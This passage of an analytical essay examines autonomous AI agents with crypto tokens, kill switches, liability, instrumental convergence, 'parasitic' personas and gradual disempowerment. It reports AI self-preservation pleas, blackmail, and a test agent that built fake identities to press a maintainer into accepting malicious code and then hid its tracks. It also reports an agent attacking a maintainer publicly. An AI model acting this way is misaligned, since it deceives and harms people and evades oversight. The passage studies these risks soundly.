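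The study's central dilemma is whether an agent should have a kill switch. A switch lets someone stop an agent that has gone wrong, but users must then trust whoever holds it, which the design was meant to avoid. Without a switch, they have to trust the model. An infrastructure developer said it's also very hard to prove that an agent has stopped for good and that no copy will start up again.

Builders have tried compromises. Spore.fun's server stops running an agent if its token's market capitalization has fallen for two weeks. The rule needs no human decision, but it's a poor safety device because it removes unpopular agents and leaves a harmful one running if its token is rising.

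A more promising suggestion was to give several people a shared power to freeze an agent. If any three of five key holders can freeze it, and each has a 10% chance of being willing to abuse that power, there is about a 0.9% chance that at least three would be willing. If each has a 20% chance of being unreachable in an emergency, the freeze fails about 6% of the time. With a single key holder, these risks would be 10% and 20%. The calculation assumes that the key holders act independently, which is not true of five co-founders of the same company.

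Hu and colleagues argue that national law is badly suited to such agents because they run on borderless networks that resist outside control. They recommend building rules into the technology, for example through registries that record an agent's identity and reputation. But a bad reputation is only a punishment if starting again is hard, and Moltbook showed how easily people can create new agents. The argument about borders also applies better to an agent's wallet than to its social media account, because X is a company that a court can order to act.

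The sample was small and made up mostly of people with a professional interest in these systems, so it provides little evidence of what ordinary users want. It is good evidence of what builders worry about, because they had little to gain from admitting their worries. The researchers also found that many of the problems had surprised the people who deployed the agents.

### Whether agents should have legal standing

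Ayrey expects governments to give AIs legal rights eventually. A modest version would let an agent own money, make contracts and be sued, without giving it a vote or any other human right. One of the study's interviewees, the creator of a blockchain social app, wanted the law to separate agents from their owners so that agents could evolve. Hu and colleagues blame the lack of legal personhood for an "accountability vacuum", in which an agent causes harm and there's no clear defendant, but they do not propose a particular law. If an agent had legal standing, a victim could claim against its wallet without first identifying an anonymous operator.

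If the agent alone were liable, its operator could keep the profits elsewhere and leave the agent with the debts. aixbt, for example, managed only a few thousand dollars while hundreds of thousands of wallets held its token. Split among those holders, that money would have come to less than a cent each.

Companies also limit their owners' liability, but their directors can lose their jobs or go to prison. An agent has no comparable reason to be careful. In interviews for *Trustless Autonomy*, a founder said that agents have no body to feel pain with, and a game developer said that nobody can punish or reward agents the way they would a human player.

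Lawmakers could reduce the problem by requiring an agent to carry insurance and keeping its operator liable for any losses the insurance doesn't cover. Before quoting a price, an insurer would want to know who holds the keys, who can change the instructions and who can stop the agent.

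## Whether these cases show AI agents gaining power

Rules on liability and insurance would matter much more if agents were likely to gain a lot of money and influence. Several writers expect this, though they disagree about how it would happen. Most were not considering accounts that post jokes.

### Why an agent might want money

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a robot built only to play chess. He argued that without special precautions it would resist its owner's attempts to switch it off and would try to acquire resources, because a robot that is off wins no games. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He called it instrumental convergence: agents with very different final goals will find many of the same means useful. The argument runs as follows:

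1. A capable agent has a goal and picks the actions that it expects to serve the goal best.
2. Money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any goal.
3. A capable agent will therefore tend to seek them, unless its other goals or its circumstances give it a reason not to.

Truth Terminal looks like a textbook case of what Omohundro and Bostrom would predict. Its professed goals, such as fart jokes, were absurd, but it asked Andreessen for hardware and financial security, which would help with almost any goal. It also asked to stay in existence. Ayrey told CIP that the first time he ran the model, it said it didn't want to be deleted and felt sad that he would turn it off when he had finished playing.

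The first premise is weak. A language model continues text, and Truth Terminal was continuing the kind of text Ayrey had trained it on, conversations in which an AI talked to a man about freedom and consciousness. Ayrey has also said that after the plea he decided to play a gullible AI researcher, so from then on his side of the conversation was a performance too. Models can learn a similar character from the wider internet. Anthropic investigated why Claude had resorted to blackmail and concluded that the original source was online text portraying AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

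The request for money is therefore poor evidence that Truth Terminal wanted money, because a model playing a cheeky AI would probably have made it too. Suppose an agent that really sought resources would ask a rich investor for money 90% of the time, and a model playing a cheeky AI would ask 80% of the time. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the agent really sought resources should raise that to about 11% after seeing the request. These numbers are invented, but the real likelihoods can't have been far apart, because Andreessen had already asked whether the account would accept a grant.

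The model's behaviour once it had more freedom is more informative. By October 2025 Ayrey had connected it to his program World Interface, which lets it run its own computer, open applications, browse the web and talk to other AIs. According to *An AI became a crypto millionaire*, its favourite application by far was X, where it often posted dozens of times a day about forests, goatse, memes, the future of AI and its ambivalent relationship with Ayrey. That list doesn't include money, but this may be because Ayrey filtered out talk of cryptocurrency. The model had also kept offering Ayrey its memecoin fortune, which an agent that valued money as a means to its own ends would be unlikely to do.

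Truth Terminal's requests are best read as lines written for a character, but they still worked. Andreessen sent real bitcoin, whether or not there was any desire behind the requests. Similarly, a model that is imitating a fictional AI may actually send a threat as a result.

The explanation matters more for predicting what other models will do. If agents seek resources because they have goals, more capable agents will do it more effectively, whatever stories they were trained on. If the behaviour comes from a character, it should vary with the character, and developers can reduce it by changing the training text. Anthropic says it has completely removed the blackmail behaviour from newer models, which gives some support to the second explanation in the case of blackmail. This is weaker evidence about agents that pursue a difficult task over many steps, where money or an extra account might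 help with the task itself.

### Ideas that people carry

Ayrey worries more about what models write than about their goals. A model can combine ideas in ways no person has thought of, especially when it talks to other models. Some of the results are catchy, and people repeat them because they are funny or because they can make money by doing so. An idea could then change the behavior of many people, even though nobody planned it and the model had no goal of spreading it.

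He told TechCrunch that Truth Terminal shows how stable AI personas can emerge spontaneously, raise their own funds and spread ideas that act like viruses. He told CIP, "We don't have our memes. Our memes have us." He also expects a feedback loop in which what people and models post today becomes training data for later models. His remedy is to fill the internet with hopeful writing. He thinks several trillion tokens of it would make future models better (tokens here are the word fragments that models read, not cryptocurrency). By a rough conversion, three trillion tokens would be more than 20,000 times the data he used to train Truth Terminal, so models would have to write nearly all of it.

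GOAT is a fair example of an idea that began in a model's output and led people to spend real money. But "spontaneously" is the wrong word, because Ayrey trained the persona and selected its output, and people supplied all the funds. Unlike a virus, the idea also spread because somebody at nearly every stage had a reason to pass it on, whether amusement or the hope of profit.

A better test of Ayrey's theory would be an idea that spread without a token. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), a post on LessWrong, describes a possible example. Lopez found chatbot users who post on behalf of a persona that has appeared in their chats. Many of the personas share a vaguely mystical outlook known as Spiralism. Some of the posts contain "seeds", texts meant to bring out a similar persona when another user gives them to a chatbot.

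Lopez thought the strongest predictors were heavy use of psychedelics or cannabis, mental illness, neurodivergence or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism. But the people involved ranged from grandmothers to successful software developers. In the post's comments, Lopez suggested that they act for the personas partly out of altruism and partly because the AI has inflated their sense of importance. They feel that a new era is beginning and that they are special for being early. Lopez considered writing that most cases were harmless, but could not honestly say so.

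CivAI's *Parasitic AI* is based on another search, of hundreds and perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts, which found much the same thing: a "strange world of humans posting on behalf of AIs". Two independent searches make the phenomenon hard to dismiss as one writer's invention.

Neither search shows how common this behavior is, because the searchers looked for people who behaved this way and had no comparable count of chatbot users who didn't. A thousand cases would be one in ten thousand users for a chatbot with ten million users, but one in a million for a chatbot with a billion. Any product that popular will have some users who develop strange beliefs around it. Measuring the rate would require a random sample of users or a company's own search of its chat logs.

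A defender of the parasite comparison could answer that the current rate matters less than whether the personas spread. Epidemiologists measure spread with the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new cases that each case causes. If 100 users start posting seeds and R is 0.5, they will lead to 100 more cases and the outbreak will end at 200. For any R below 1, the total is 100/(1 − R). If R is 2, the tenth round alone will add more than 100,000 cases, so a condition with an R above 1 deserves attention while it is still rare.

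Nobody appears to have measured R for these personas, and most cases may not come from other cases at all. Millions of people talk to copies of the same few models, so a slight tendency in one model could produce similar personas in many separate chats, just as pairs of Claude models drifted towards spiritual subjects without Ayrey's prompts. Researchers could distinguish this from spread between cases by checking whether new cases followed exposure to a seed, and whether cases stopped when the company replaced the model.

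*Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up to Lopez's post, similarly asks what the parasite comparison predicts, noting that it had so far been mostly descriptive. *Immunodeficiency to Parasitic AI* instead widens the term to cover any system that uses people as mere means to a machine's ends. It compares these people to ants infected with a fungus that makes them climb to a good height for releasing its spores. The wider definition makes the claim harder to test, because it might also include a delivery app that sends a courier across town.

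The comparison to a parasite fits Truth Terminal badly in any case. Lopez argues that a persona can be parasitic even if its user consents, but a parasite still benefits by harming its host. Early holders did the most to spread GOAT, and they stood to gain from it. People who bought late bore most of the losses, and their money went to other people in the market.

### Handing over influence for gain

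Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI wanting power and without any single breakthrough. Their argument can be put in four steps:

1. Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people can vote, buy and refuse, and partly because these systems need people's work and cooperation.
2. As AI gets better and cheaper at that work, companies and governments that use it will tend to outcompete those that don't.
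3. A system that needs people less has less reason to serve them, and changes in one system can weaken people's position in the others.
4. People could therefore lose their influence bit by bit, perhaps irreversibly, through choices that each made sense to whoever made them.

The token cases closely match the part about voluntary choices. Andreessen and Pash funded agents willingly, without being tricked. Fans donated tokens because they hoped to profit, and people gave OpenClaw agents access to their files because it was convenient. These choices explain what happened without assuming that the AI had a plan.

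The cases stop matching at the third step, because nobody came to depend on these agents. When agent tokens lost more than 90% of their value, the holders lost money, but no hospital, shop or government office stopped working. People also kept most of the influence. Operators could usually stop their agents, and a few traders took most of the profits. Lobstar Wilde, for example, was not accumulating power when it gave its tokens to a stranger who told it a sad story about a lobster.

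*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes tracking how much AI systems spend without human supervision. The token cases suggest this will be difficult, since even a public blockchain doesn't show whether software or a person decided on a payment. A useful measure would also need operators' records of who approved each payment.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that increases the risk. In their scenario, society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", but people have often resisted or redirected new technologies. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of an invention to an open door, which people can still decide whether to walk through.

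The agents in these cases met plenty of resistance. X restricted automated replies and closed chatbot accounts, Sage made its agents ask permission before contacting strangers, and many charities seem to have ignored the agents' emails. Jedlička is right that forecasts omitting this resistance will exaggerate how smoothly agents gain influence.

Still, X lost little by closing spam accounts, and Sage could slow its agents down without going out of business. A company whose payroll and customer service ran on agents would lose much more by stopping them, and its competitors might not stop theirs. Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with that later stage, and a memecoin boom provides almost no evidence about it either way. Jedlička shows that resistance is likely but not that it would succeed.

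Jedlička also draws on the sociologist Robert Merton's idea of the self-fulfilling prophecy. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, buyers paid more for GOAT because they believed that an AI was getting rich on its own, and their purchases made Truth Terminal's wallet worth a million dollars on paper. A false or exaggerated belief about an agent's independence can therefore bring it real money, at least for as long as people hold the belief. This modest kind of influence requires very little from the AI.

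### What curation leaves open

A sceptic could object that Truth Terminal gives little support to any of these arguments. Ayrey curated the account so heavily that its success may be due mostly to him.

Sceptics can argue that when an operator chooses which drafts to publish, the published posts do not show how reliable the model is. If one draft in a hundred is brilliant, an operator who reads 300 drafts has a 95% chance of finding at least one to publish. With a model that writes one brilliant draft in ten, reading about 30 gives the same chance. Followers would see equally good posts from both models and could not tell that one was ten times as reliable as the other. The same applied to much of Moltbook, where the timing of posts suggested that people had often intervened.

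The cases are still informative. An operator can only choose from what the model writes, so Truth Terminal's best lines show what its model could sometimes produce. A second model could also do the selecting, which might leave the operator only to set up the system, but it is unclear whether models have the taste to select well.

The sceptic's objection is weakest against newer evidence from controlled tests, in which nobody hand-picks the agent's best moments. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that time horizons on its largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025.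 Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. If that pace continued, they would reach 160 hours, a working month, in about nine months.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, comes closer to social media. AISI gave agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, about one in five of that model's runs.

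In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project to help solve the challenge. It researched the project's maintainers (the people who decide which changes to accept), created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone confronted it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left.

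This is much better evidence for Omohundro's argument than Truth Terminal's wish list. The fake accounts were a means to an end, and nobody had asked for them or told the agent to deceive anyone. But AISI had switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe there was no permitted solution. It is unclear how far the agent thought the people were real.

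In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined that last question in simulated copies of the test. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. The belief that the targets were simulated is therefore at best a partial excuse. AISI (2026) points out that the findings also matter outside testing, because people increasingly leave models to carry out long tasks unsupervised.

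At least one comparable incident has happened outside a test. Anthropic (2026) describes how an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun offered code to matplotlib, a library for drawing graphs. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. OpenClaw's owners can write their agents' personality files, so someone may have made this agent more combative than most. Even so, an agent that publishes such an attack can damage a person's reputation without having any followers, since a search engine may show the article to anyone who looks up that person's name.

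### Why an audience is harder

Neither METR's results nor AISI's show that an agent can keep an audience. METR's longest tasks have answers that a computer can check, and performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Models also did worse on some tests of judgment in the same update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing the funniest of thirty drafts is a different skill, but it also depends on judgment that a computer can't easily check.

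A company could in principle train a model to maximise likes and follower counts, which are easy to measure, as it might train one to pass software tests. But a joke, unlike a correct program, gets worse each time people see it. Accounts also compete for the same readers' time, which is probably partly why more capable models raised less money in the AI Village.

The agent in AISI's test needed approval from one maintainer, and its campaign lasted at most a few days. Its fake accounts could imitate a group of supporters, but not provide an audience that would return the next month. Neuro-sama does have a returning audience, but performs alongside Vedal.
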